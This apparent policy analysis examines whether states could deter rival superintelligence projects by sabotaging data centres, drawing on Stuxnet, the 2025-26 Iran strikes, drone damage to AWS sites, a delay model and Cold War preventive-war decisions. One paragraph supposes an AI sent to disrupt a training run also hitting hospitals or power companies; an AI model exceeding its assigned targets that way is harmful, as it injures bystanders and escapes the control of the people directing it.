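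Stuxnet, the best-known cyberattack on industrial machinery, had a limited effect. The computer worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. According to Abecassis, it probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. Iran replaced the broken machines within months and kept enriching uranium. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years, partly because nobody knows how quickly Iran would have expanded the plant without the attack.

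In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for 12 days, damaging nuclear sites and killing more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. American bombers dropped twelve of their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, which lies deep inside a mountain. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, but the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

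The attackers also lost track of some of the material they were trying to destroy. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Afterwards it suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and inspectors could not check where the uranium was. A state that bombed a rival's data centres might similarly lose track of surviving chips and copies of models, which are much easier to move than uranium.

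On 28 February 2026, less than a year after the 2025 strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. However long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme, they had not settled the dispute over it. Iran was also an easier opponent than a great power would be, because it had weak air defences and no nuclear weapons.

### The data centres in the Gulf

Iran retaliated in 2026 with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states, and hit Amazon data centres. According to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, Reuters called this the first known case of military action disrupting a data centre run by a major American technology company.

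In early March, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. In comments quoted by Fortune (2026), AWS described structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting. The outages affected businesses, banks and government bodies, according to The National (2026). On 3 March, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported AWS's warning that recovery would be "prolonged".

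The warning proved correct. On 30 April AWS said it still needed several months to restore its UAE operations, where its status page listed 37 services as disrupted. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that AWS had also stopped billing customers there. In Bahrain, damage to a second group of data centres in April made the whole AWS region unavailable.

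On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones (clusters of one or more data centres) in the UAE. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that the company had tried every way of recovering what customers had left in Bahrain. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) describes how some customers lost their data permanently. In late October, more than seven months after the first strikes, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported no restoration. AWS had promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

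This is good evidence for one part of the case for MAIM. A few drone strikes put modern data centres out of service for more than six months, and even a company with Amazon's money and expertise could not speed up the repairs. The war was partly responsible for the delay, because Bahrain came under attack again while AWS was still dealing with the first damage. EnterpriseAM also reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz delayed some data centre construction in the region.

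But much of the work continued elsewhere. After the first strike, AWS advised its customers in Bahrain to move to other regions, and most did before the second group of data centres failed. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a second-hand Czech account, reports that the ride-hailing company Careem moved overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully restored.

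A frontier AI project would be harder to move than Careem was, because it may need tens of thousands of closely connected chips, and few places have that many idle. But Iran was attacking a handful of sites in small countries within easy range of its drones. An attack on computing sites in the American or Chinese interior would have to travel much farther and get past much stronger defences.

The strikes do not seem to have put investors off. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of large AI building projects in the Gulf generally continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. Companies and governments have started to consider how to survive another attack. The UAE is considering splitting a planned five-gigawatt AI campus into a network of sites across the country. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that it has also considered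 putting data centres underground. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), an Oracle executive says the software company has added a couple of sites in those two countries in six months and is reluctant to reveal where they all are. A second attack on Gulf data centres would therefore probably achieve less than the first.

### How long an attack delays a project

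A simple model helps to separate the two things that determine the delay, which are how much the attacker destroys and how quickly the victim replaces it. Assume that a project's progress is proportional to its computing power. An attack destroys a fraction *f* of the chips, and the replacements all arrive *R* months later. In the meantime the project runs at 1 − *f* of its normal speed, so by the time the replacements arrive it has lost

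*f* × *R*

months of work.

If replacement takes six months and the attacker destroys 11 percent of the chips, the share of centrifuges that Stuxnet affected, the delay is 0.66 months, or about three weeks. Destroying 90 percent delays the project by 5.4 months. Even destroying every chip delays it by only six months, because it then resumes at full speed with everything its researchers had already learned.

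| Share of chips destroyed | Delay if replacement takes two weeks | Delay if it takes six months | Delay if it takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.5 days | 3 weeks | 2.6 months |
| 50% | 1 week | 3 months | 1 year |
| 90% | 13 days | 5.4 months | 1 year and 10 months |
| 100% | 2 weeks | 6 months | 2 years |

Replacement time matters as much as the share of chips destroyed. Destroying half of a project's chips when replacements take two years sets it back twice as long as destroying all of them when replacements take six months. The Gulf strikes suggest that six months may be too short an estimate for a damaged building, at least in a war. But it may be far too long for a project that can borrow working chips from another building.

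The formula also overstates what a small attack can do near the end of a project. Suppose a project is 30 days from finishing when it loses 11 percent of its chips. It can finish on the remaining chips in about 34 days without waiting for replacements, so the attack delays it by about four days instead of the three weeks the formula gives. An attacker that waits for clear evidence may therefore have to destroy nearly all of the project's chips to make much difference.

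To stop a project for years, the attacker would have to strike repeatedly. Suppose the project needs 12 more months at full speed, replacement chips arrive every six months, and the attacker destroys 90 percent of the project's chips each time they arrive. The project would then take ten years, which might be long enough for governments to agree on something better, but the attacker would have to strike 20 times. The victim is also unlikely to rebuild the same way each time. If it spreads out its chips after the first attack so that each later attack destroys only half of them, it would finish in about 29 months, after five attacks.

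These numbers make deterrence by denial look difficult, because the developer is deciding whether the project is worth starting. In the earlier example, with a gain of 100 and a lost investment of 10, the saboteur had to push the chance of success below about 9 percent. A single attack that delays the project by five months leaves the chance far above that if the developer expects to finish afterwards. A campaign of attacks might lower it enough, but only if the developer believes its rival would keep attacking for years.

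The case for sabotage is stronger if the prize depends on being far ahead. The commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that states should worry much more about the gap between them than about how capable any one country's AI is. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. If China destroyed 90 percent of the leading American project's chips, that lead would fall to just over two weeks. An American government that expected this would have little hope of gaining a monopoly, even though its project would survive.

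However, the United States could do the same to China. If each side lost 5.4 months, the lead would go back to six months and both projects would continue. Closing the gap also doesn't help a government that mainly fears loss of control, because two projects two weeks apart are at least as likely to cut corners as two projects six months apart, and probably more so.

### A few large sites or hundreds of targets

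Hendrycks and Khoja base their confidence in sabotage on three weaknesses of today's AI industry. Frontier development takes place in large data centres that are hard to hide or bury. Security at most labs is "remarkably lax". Developers also depend on fragile supply chains for their most advanced chips, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could cut off a rival's supply for months or even years. They add that a developer would need a lot of time and effort to fix these weaknesses, and would fall behind competitors that did not stop to protect themselves.

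Mazarr thinks the threat is not credible, repeating an argument he made with two RAND colleagues in 2025. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney are less certain, but they point out that a country can rebuild its data centres, move training to another facility or spread the computing over many sites. A determined enough government could also put the work underground.

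Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a target. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that only a few sites could run a recursion at the frontier today, in which case an attacker could interrupt one without hitting hundreds of places. But chips in ordinary commercial data centres could take over some of the work. Suppose a project uses a quarter of a country's suitable chips and loses 90 percent of them. The government could replace them all by taking 30 percent of the chips that other customers were using. If that took two weeks, the attack would delay the project by 13 days instead of 5.4 months.

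To prevent that, the attacker would also have to destroy the commercial data centres, and with them the ordinary AI services that MAIM is supposed to leave alone. Mazarr's figure of hundreds of targets would then be realistic. A company would have less reason to stay within the permitted limits if its customers' data centres would be targets anyway.

Some of the work would be easier to move than the rest. A large training run is difficult to split between distant sites because the chips have to exchange data constantly, though Wildeford and Delaney expect progress in decentralised training to make this easier. The other part of a recursion, in which thousands of copies of an AI do research, is easier to divide because the copies can run in different buildings. So an attack on the largest sites might delay the training of the next model without stopping the research that goes into it.

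Lax security is weaker evidence than it first appears that a state could stop a rival's project. Poor security lets a foreign state in, but the damage it can do depends on how quickly the developer notices and how good its backups are. The developer would also probably improve its security after the first attack, even if that slowed its work.

Cyberattacks are also harder to use as a deterrent because a state cannot easily show a rival what it could do. It can let the rival's satellites count its bombers and missiles without making them less dangerous, but if it reveals how it would get into the rival's network, the rival will fix the weakness. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a state could make a convincing threat if it were not confident that the attack would work.

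Fragile chip supply is the most serious of the three weaknesses because it increases *R*. If an attacker could destroy 90 percent of a project's chips and prevent it from getting new ones for two years, the project would be delayed by almost two years. Blocking the supply without destroying any chips would delay it much less, since the project could keep using the chips it had.

The United States can threaten China's supply of AI chips at less risk to itself than China can threaten the American supply. It already restricts the sale of leading AI chips to China. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones, and China could stop that production by blockading or invading the island. But doing so would start the war that American strategists have spent decades preparing for, and would also cut off any chips China gets from the same factories.

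### What happens in tabletop exercises

Abecassis reports on two tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, in which people played governments and AI companies and decided move by move what to do. The players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides then kept making progress, but more slowly, and the situation was fairly stable. He had not come across a game in which unrestricted spying, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

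Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar board game about the AI race, with teams for governments such as China and the United States. Its developers found that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. They say this concern has been growing over time.

Games like these are better evidence about what people might choose than about what would work. When a player orders a cyberattack, the rules or the person running the game determine how much damage it does. If the organisers think sabotage only slows AI down, it will only slow AI down in their games. Players also know that nobody will die if they order an air strike, which may make them bolder than real leaders.

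Still, the players' choices are a problem for MAIM. In the games Abecassis describes, both sides knew that sabotage was possible but kept racing, and treated sabotage as one of the downsides. Root similarly finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium in a simple model of the race.

### Better algorithms and better hackers

Destroying chips will probably become less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose a project permanently loses 11 percent of its chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, then after about 39 days the remaining chips will do as much as the full set did before the loss. A project that lost 90 percent would need about two years and a month.

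Those figures are probably too favourable to the developer, because researchers also need chips to find and test better algorithms, and a project left with a tenth of its computing power would do this more slowly. It could still use algorithms published by researchers elsewhere. An attack on hardware would also leave most of the project's knowledge intact. Iraq's and Iran's scientists knew more about building nuclear facilities the second time than the first, and AI researchers would have the same advantage.

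Better algorithms also increase the number of sites an attacker has to consider. At the same rate, a project that needs 90,000 chips today will need only 10,000 in two years. A country may have a handful of sites with 90,000 suitable chips and dozens with 10,000. The large sites that Hendrycks and Khoja describe would still matter for the most advanced work, but attacking them would no longer prevent a rival from reaching the level considered dangerous today at another site.

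As AI models improve, states with access to the best ones may also be able to attempt more cyberattacks with fewer skilled people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, already tests how well advanced models can carry out such attacks.

An AI might also attack targets it was not told to attack. A government climbing an escalation ladder needs its attacks to hit only the intended targets. If an AI sent to disrupt one training run also disabled a hospital network or a power company, the victim would see a much bigger attack than the government had ordered. Simulated tests cannot show how often this would happen against a real AI company with its own defenders.

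Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before anyone else does. Wildeford and Delaney think large advances in AI-enabled attack or defence could change how easily China could steal American models, and the same should be true of sabotage. It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall. In a recursion, however, the developer has an obvious advantage, because it has the most capable AI and can assign thousands of copies to protecting the project, while its rival has to attack with an older or stolen model.

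The developer's defences may therefore improve fastest while its rival is still gathering evidence and trying milder forms of escalation. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient even without a recursion. A rival that expects defences to improve in either case has a reason to attack early, while its cyberweapons still work and the important chips are still in a few buildings, even though the evidence against the project will be weakest then.

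## Deciding whether to attack: the Cold War cases

A state that can stop a rival's project will not deter the rival if the rival thinks the attack will never come. For denial to work, the rival must be very sure that an attack would come and that it would succeed. In the earlier example, a project was worth trying if its chance of success was above about 9 percent. Suppose that the project would certainly succeed if left alone. If the rival is 95 percent sure that an attack will come and 95 percent sure that it would work, the project still has almost a 10 percent chance of success and is just worth trying.

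The Cold War provides some evidence about how willing nuclear powers are to attack a rival's weapons programme. American leaders considered attacking the Soviet Union before it had many bombs, and later China's nuclear plants, but did neither. Soviet leaders raised the same possibility about China in 1969 and did not go ahead either.

### The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1955

In January 1946 Major General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the first atomic bombs, wrote a memorandum on the army's future. If Americans were "ruthlessly realistic", he argued, they would not let any country that wasn't a firm ally make or possess atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it could threaten the United States. Groves was proposing something close to MAIM, except that only one side would carry out sabotage.

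The United States had limited means to carry out such a policy. It had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, and it did not know where all the Soviet plants were. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed the existing war plan, which called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the bombing to kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, or the Red Army to lose its ability to overrun Western Europe.

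The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was the best-known civilian to consider war while only the United States had atomic weapons, and people still argue about what he recommended. In September 1945 he wrote to a friend that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating it. In 1948 he wrote to an American correspondent that he did not expect the Russians to yield without war, and that war would be worthwhile even if they overran Western Europe first. That November, newspapers reported that he had called for an atomic war in a speech at Westminster School. He replied in *The Times* that he had urged the democracies to be ready to use force and to make that clear to Russia, but had not urged immediate war.

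In 1953 Russell called the story that he had supported preventive war a Communist invention. In 1959 he told the BBC that he had wanted to put great pressure on the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and had thought it might be necessary to fight if the Soviets kept refusing. His defenders stress that this was a conditional threat, which he hoped would succeed without a war. But he conceded in the interview that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. Under MAIM, too, a government that sincerely hopes never to attack would still need to persuade its rival, and probably itself, that it would.

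After the first Soviet atomic test, the State and Defense Departments prepared NSC-68, a review of American strategy for President Truman. In April 1950, it described the Soviet leadership as bent on imposing its authority on the rest of the world and estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. NSC-68 considered whether the United States should go to war before then, but rejected this because an atomic attack would probably not force the Soviet Union to give in, and Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia. It also judged that most Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant. It recommended a large military build-up instead.

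A few officials still argued publicly for preventive war after fighting broke out in Korea that June. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in Boston that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned the speech. The Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. On 1 September Truman told the country by radio that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators", publicly giving up the threat that a policy like Groves's would have depended on.

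President Eisenhower took the idea more seriously in private. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, he wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might force Americans to ask whether they had a duty to start a war at the best moment they could choose. The following year, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this violated the country's principles. Eisenhower doubted there was anything to win, telling senior officers in June 1954 that victory would leave a starving wasteland without a government from the Elbe to Vladivostok. By January 1955, his administration's basic security policy explicitly rejected preventive war and any act meant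 to provoke war.

The Soviet Union later acquired the means to destroy the United States, as the advocates of war had feared, but the two countries never fought each other directly on a large scale. American restraint might have turned out badly, but it shows that a government can believe its enemy wants to dominate the world, watch its advantage disappear and still not attack.

### China, 1963 and 1964

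President Kennedy regarded a Chinese bomb as a grave danger, and in the last year of his life he looked for ways to prevent one. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the planning from declassified files in a winter 2000–01 article. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the defence secretary options ranging from diplomatic pressure and propaganda to sabotage, a blockade, conventional air attacks and a nuclear strike on a selected target. These options formed an escalation ladder much like the one that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

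In July 1963 Kennedy instructed his envoy Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, to ask how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev felt about limiting China's nuclear programme, and whether he would act himself or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, came to Washington with proposals for raids on the mainland. Kennedy asked him whether it would be possible to fly 300 to 500 men to a nuclear site as remote as Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, without losing the aircraft on the way.

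In April 1964, Robert Johnson of the State Department's planning staff compared four ways to attack China's nuclear programme: an American air attack with conventional bombs, an air attack by Taiwan, sabotage by agents already in China, and sabotage by teams that Taiwan would parachute in. He expected even a successful attack only to delay the programme, and warned that the United States might not have found all the important plants. He also thought that China's weapons would be few and vulnerable for a long time, so its leaders would use them cautiously. He therefore concluded that a Chinese bomb did not justify "great political costs or high military risks", though an attack might be easier to justify as part of a response to Chinese aggression elsewhere.

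President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers reached much the same conclusion on 15 September 1964, seven weeks before a presidential election. They preferred letting China test a bomb to having the United States launch an unprovoked attack alone. If the United States were already fighting China for some other reason, they would seriously consider attacking its nuclear sites. They also wanted to ask the Soviet Union again about joint action. Ten days later the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and thought it would matter mainly for its psychological effect in Asia. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

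Doubts about the intelligence were justified. In late August American analysts had recognised that the test site at Lop Nur was nearly ready, but they predicted no test before the end of the year because they thought China lacked the material for a bomb. They believed Baotou had a reactor producing plutonium, but the plant there made nuclear fuel, and the first bomb used uranium enriched at Lanzhou. If Kennedy's 500 men had destroyed everything at Baotou, China could still have tested its bomb on schedule.

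Some officials thought the decision was a mistake. In December 1964 George Rathjens, of the U.S. arms control agency, questioned Robert Johnson's assumption that a nuclear-armed China would change little. He thought the case for an attack should be reconsidered. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967. In 1972 President Nixon visited Beijing to enlist China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

### China in 1969

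By 1969 China had a small nuclear arsenal, although few of its weapons could reach the western Soviet Union. In March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on an island in the Ussuri River, and fighting continued at intervals through the summer. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Davydov said such an attack would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and might discredit Mao Zedong enough for his opponents to take over.

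Later that month the CIA director, Richard Helms, told reporters that Soviet officials were also sounding out foreign communist parties. American officials did not encourage the Soviets. Nixon had already told his advisers that a Chinese defeat in a war with the Soviet Union would be against American interests. On 5 September Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel grew into a massive breach of the peace.

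The Soviet Union's reasons for holding back are much less clear, because its leaders' deliberations are still mostly secret. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote in his memoirs that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use very large nuclear weapons. According to Shevchenko, General Nikolai Ogarkov answered that a few bombs would not defeat a country as large as China and that attacking with many could start a world war. Shevchenko also described the prospect of American opposition as an important restraint. His account is second-hand, and historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders were seriously considering an attack or only trying to frighten China into talks.

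The Soviet threat helped to get China to negotiate over the border, but it did not stop China's weapons programme. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport on 11 September, and formal negotiations began in October. Michael Gerson, who studied the crisis for the American research organisation CNA in 2010, argues that Chinese leaders had discounted Soviet nuclear threats until Helms's remarks persuaded them that the danger was real. Mao was worried enough to have senior officials leave the capital. China still carried out two nuclear tests in late September, including one of a hydrogen bomb.

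### The recurring reasons for holding back

| Reason | Soviet Union, 1945–55 | China, 1963–64 | China, 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful intelligence | Important plants in unknown places | Wrong beliefs about what the main suspected plant made | Less serious, since Soviet engineers had helped to design the main plants |
| Fear of a wider war | The Red Army could take Western Europe | China could retaliate elsewhere in Asia | A long war with a vast country, and possible nuclear retaliation |
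| Allied and public opinion | Expected revulsion at an unprovoked attack | High political cost, with no Soviet partner to share it | American opposition |
| Belief that they could live with the new power | A military build-up would contain it | China would have few weapons and use them cautiously | Talks could settle the border |

The last of these reasons would weaken most if leaders expected a rival's superintelligence to bring permanent domination. Robert Johnson's case against attacking China depended on that reason. He considered the Chinese bomb manageable because the United States would remain far stronger and could retaliate. A government facing the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would have neither advantage. American leaders in 1950 also thought they faced a hostile bid for world domination, but they expected to keep enough power to resist it.

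Public opinion might also shift if people came to share the leaders' fears. The attacker would still have trouble justifying bombing or hacking a country over something that country's computers might do later. Allies would also be divided. A country protected by the United States might worry more about losing American protection in a war than about American superintelligence.

Uncertain intelligence would restrain leaders less, because those who put the stakes at 100 to one could justify an attack on very weak evidence. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence on AI progress good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Leaders who were afraid enough might accept weaker evidence, but they still could not attack a data centre without knowing where it was.

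The danger of a wider war is now greater than it was in any of the three cases. When the United States considered attacking the Soviet Union in the 1940s and China in 1964, neither could have retaliated with nuclear weapons against American cities. When the Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969, China could have done only limited damage in return. Today the United States and China could each devastate the other.

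### When preventive attacks become likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examine whether AGI could tempt states to behave differently. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025). In plain words they are:

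- how the balance of power is expected to shift;
- how well the available kinds of preventive action would work;
- what those actions would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

Conflict here includes a rival making excessive demands once it is stronger, so a government can expect to suffer later without expecting an invasion. Burdette and Demelash think attacks are most likely if leaders believe that AGI will produce explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first country to get there to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the country behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

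As a rough example, suppose a government considers permanent domination exactly as bad as a general war and thinks a rival's project has a 50 percent chance of leading to domination. If an attack would cut that chance to 30 percent, it is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 20 percentage points to the chance of general war. If the attack would only delay the project and cut the chance to 45 percent, the limit is five points.

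Now suppose the government thinks it already faces a 15 percent chance of general war with the rival, and that attacking would raise this to 30 percent. Attacking adds only 15 points of risk, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of domination by 20 points. If the government thought peace was otherwise certain, attacking would add the full 30 points, which is too much for the same benefit. Leaders who consider war inevitable are therefore more dangerous, and their threats are easier to believe, even when they know no more about the rival's AI than other leaders would.

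Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This fits poorly with MAIM, which relies on the countries that are behind to restrain the leader. A state that already has AGI may be able to attack with less fear of the response, whereas a state without it would be attacking a stronger opponent. In the three Cold War cases, too, the stronger power was the one that considered attacking.

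Even a low probability of war is worrying when the war could be nuclear. In a passage that Clark also quotes, Burdette and Demelash write that leaders might "roll the iron dice" only if they believed both that a rival's AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that force could prevent this without starting a general war that guaranteed the same fate. American planners in 1950 may have come close to the first belief, but they did not hold the second.

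Clark sees a dilemma in these findings for people who advise governments. Keeping officials ignorant of what powerful AI might do seems irresponsible, but officials who understand it may be more willing to attack. MAIM's threat depends on that willingness, so advocates who want the threat to work have to spread a belief that makes war more likely.

### Whether leaders would need to attack

James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that countries will have no good reason for a preventive attack, because nuclear weapons will continue to protect them from conquest. He compares much of the debate to Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, every defence fails as soon as someone imagines a way around it. The only rational policy would then be to destroy AGI research everywhere, by force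 if necessary. Racing to get AGI first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with that power.

Fearon focuses on what AGI would struggle to do. Even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. A perfect missile shield would not stop a country from smuggling nuclear bombs into an enemy's cities or hiding them underwater near the enemy's ports. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, he notes, yet nobody dares to invade it to overthrow its government. He concludes that rapid economic growth from AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

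Fearon argues that nuclear weapons turned serious conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches into auctions. The stronger wrestler can win even if he cares less about the outcome, but in an auction the weaker side can keep bidding by raising the risk of nuclear war, so it matters which side cares more. If he is right, a government that is behind in AI can refuse a rival's demands without first attacking the rival's data centres.

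A defender of MAIM could instead use the auction to argue that a state that believes its survival depends on stopping a project might accept more risk than one that merely wants superintelligence, so its threat to attack would be believable. But this works only while the attacker cares more than the victim, and once the attacker's missiles have hit American or Chinese territory, the victim has more at stake than an AI project.

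Fearon's argument will keep the peace only if governments accept it. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, warns in the same volume that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

In another chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller explains why Chinese leaders might not want to attack. They might plan to let American companies make the breakthroughs and then copy them, expecting China to be better at using the technology. They would then have more reason to spy on American laboratories than to wreck them. They might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI built by a private company. Either view would make a Chinese threat of sabotage less believable.

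Governments can try to make a threat more believable by publicly committing to carry it out, so that backing down would be embarrassing. Mueller doubts that this achieves much. Leaders dislike losing their freedom to choose, and he notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to follow through on such threats in the past decade. Some threats are believable without such a commitment because carrying them out is in the state's immediate interest. Quiet sabotage may be one of these, because some forms of it would have very few drawbacks for the state.

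RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about what AGI will do may strengthen the pressure for preventive action, or may discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is still unclear. In the Cold War, uncertainty mostly discouraged them. Sarah Kreps nonetheless considers the ambiguous period before AGI the most dangerous, because states are likely to misjudge one another, and argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is itself a large part of the danger. A faster race would give leaders less time to misjudge a project, but also less time to decide against attacking it.

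Brundage would have a coalition of complying states threaten force, but only against extreme violations of agreed safety and security standards. He distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike, which he thinks becomes more likely partly because no such standards exist. Such a threat would address the political objection that stopped American officials in 1964, since the attackers could point to a rule the other side had broken, but retaliation would be just as dangerous.

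### How analysts and governments discuss it now

*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The report also advises the government to track progress towards AGI more closely and to open diplomatic channels with China. It recommends being ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first, which implies that a Chinese lead need not be permanent.

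The CNAS report is cautious about the premise that would justify an attack, which is that building AGI would make a country dominant. It argues that this would not happen automatically, because the country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, which might prove unworkable. It divides the future into phases according to whether neither country, one or both have AGI, but warns that these could blur together if AGI does not arrive as a distinct, observable event. A government planning to attack while its rival was "on the cusp" might then be unable to tell when to strike.

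Jacob Stokes, who works on Indo-Pacific security at CNAS, discussed the proposal at an online event the week after publication. He said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. American planning on China was at roughly this stage in 1963, when officials were examining an option that nobody had decided to use.

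The report recommended an exercise, not an attack. But OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, describes it as suggesting military strikes and says the idea was widely criticised as reckless. A Chinese official who read only the headline could easily take it as a threat, even though no American leader had decided to make one. Neither government is known to have told the other that it would attack an AI project.

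How China would respond depends partly on whether its leaders take superintelligence seriously. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), expects China to watch American AI closely and learn a good deal about it. But it notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. According to CNAS, AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

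Chinese scepticism could fade quickly. Khrushchev and Dobrynin played down the Chinese bomb in 1963 and 1964, but by 1969 Soviet diplomats were asking about destroying the plants that made it.

### The reply that norms will shift

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. But they argue that norms adapt to strategic realities, and point out that mutually assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Once security officials understood the danger, they would find it easier to justify sabotage to their own citizens and to other governments.

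An older argument also supports them. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in a Pentagon reading room, the balance of power usually discourages war because outsiders help whichever side is losing. But when one state is growing too strong by natural processes, by the same logic a preventive war against it may be necessary. A recursion could be an extreme case of such growth.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI and that military hackers already have a mandate to prepare attacks on its technology. They assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to this as American ones. They are probably right about the preparation, but a rival can learn little from it about what political leaders will decide. American officers prepared options for attacking Chinese nuclear plants, and presidents and their advisers turned them down.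 Those leaders also understood very well what nuclear weapons could do, and this made them more careful.

Norms did change after 1945, at first against preventive war. Some American officials discussed it openly in 1950, but within five years formal policy had ruled it out. More recently, governments have become readier to attack nuclear programmes. In 1981 the United States joined the rest of the Security Council in condemning Israel's raid on Iraq's reactor, but in 2025 it bombed Iran's nuclear sites itself. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction, but the support is limited because neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

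A nuclear-armed rival could reasonably believe a threat of spying and quiet sabotage, because governments already do both and the risk to the attacker is fairly small. It has much less reason to believe a threat to bomb its data centres. But quiet sabotage would probably only slow the project down, so the most believable threats in MAIM are also the least able to deter by denial.

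## Keeping the standoff from turning into war

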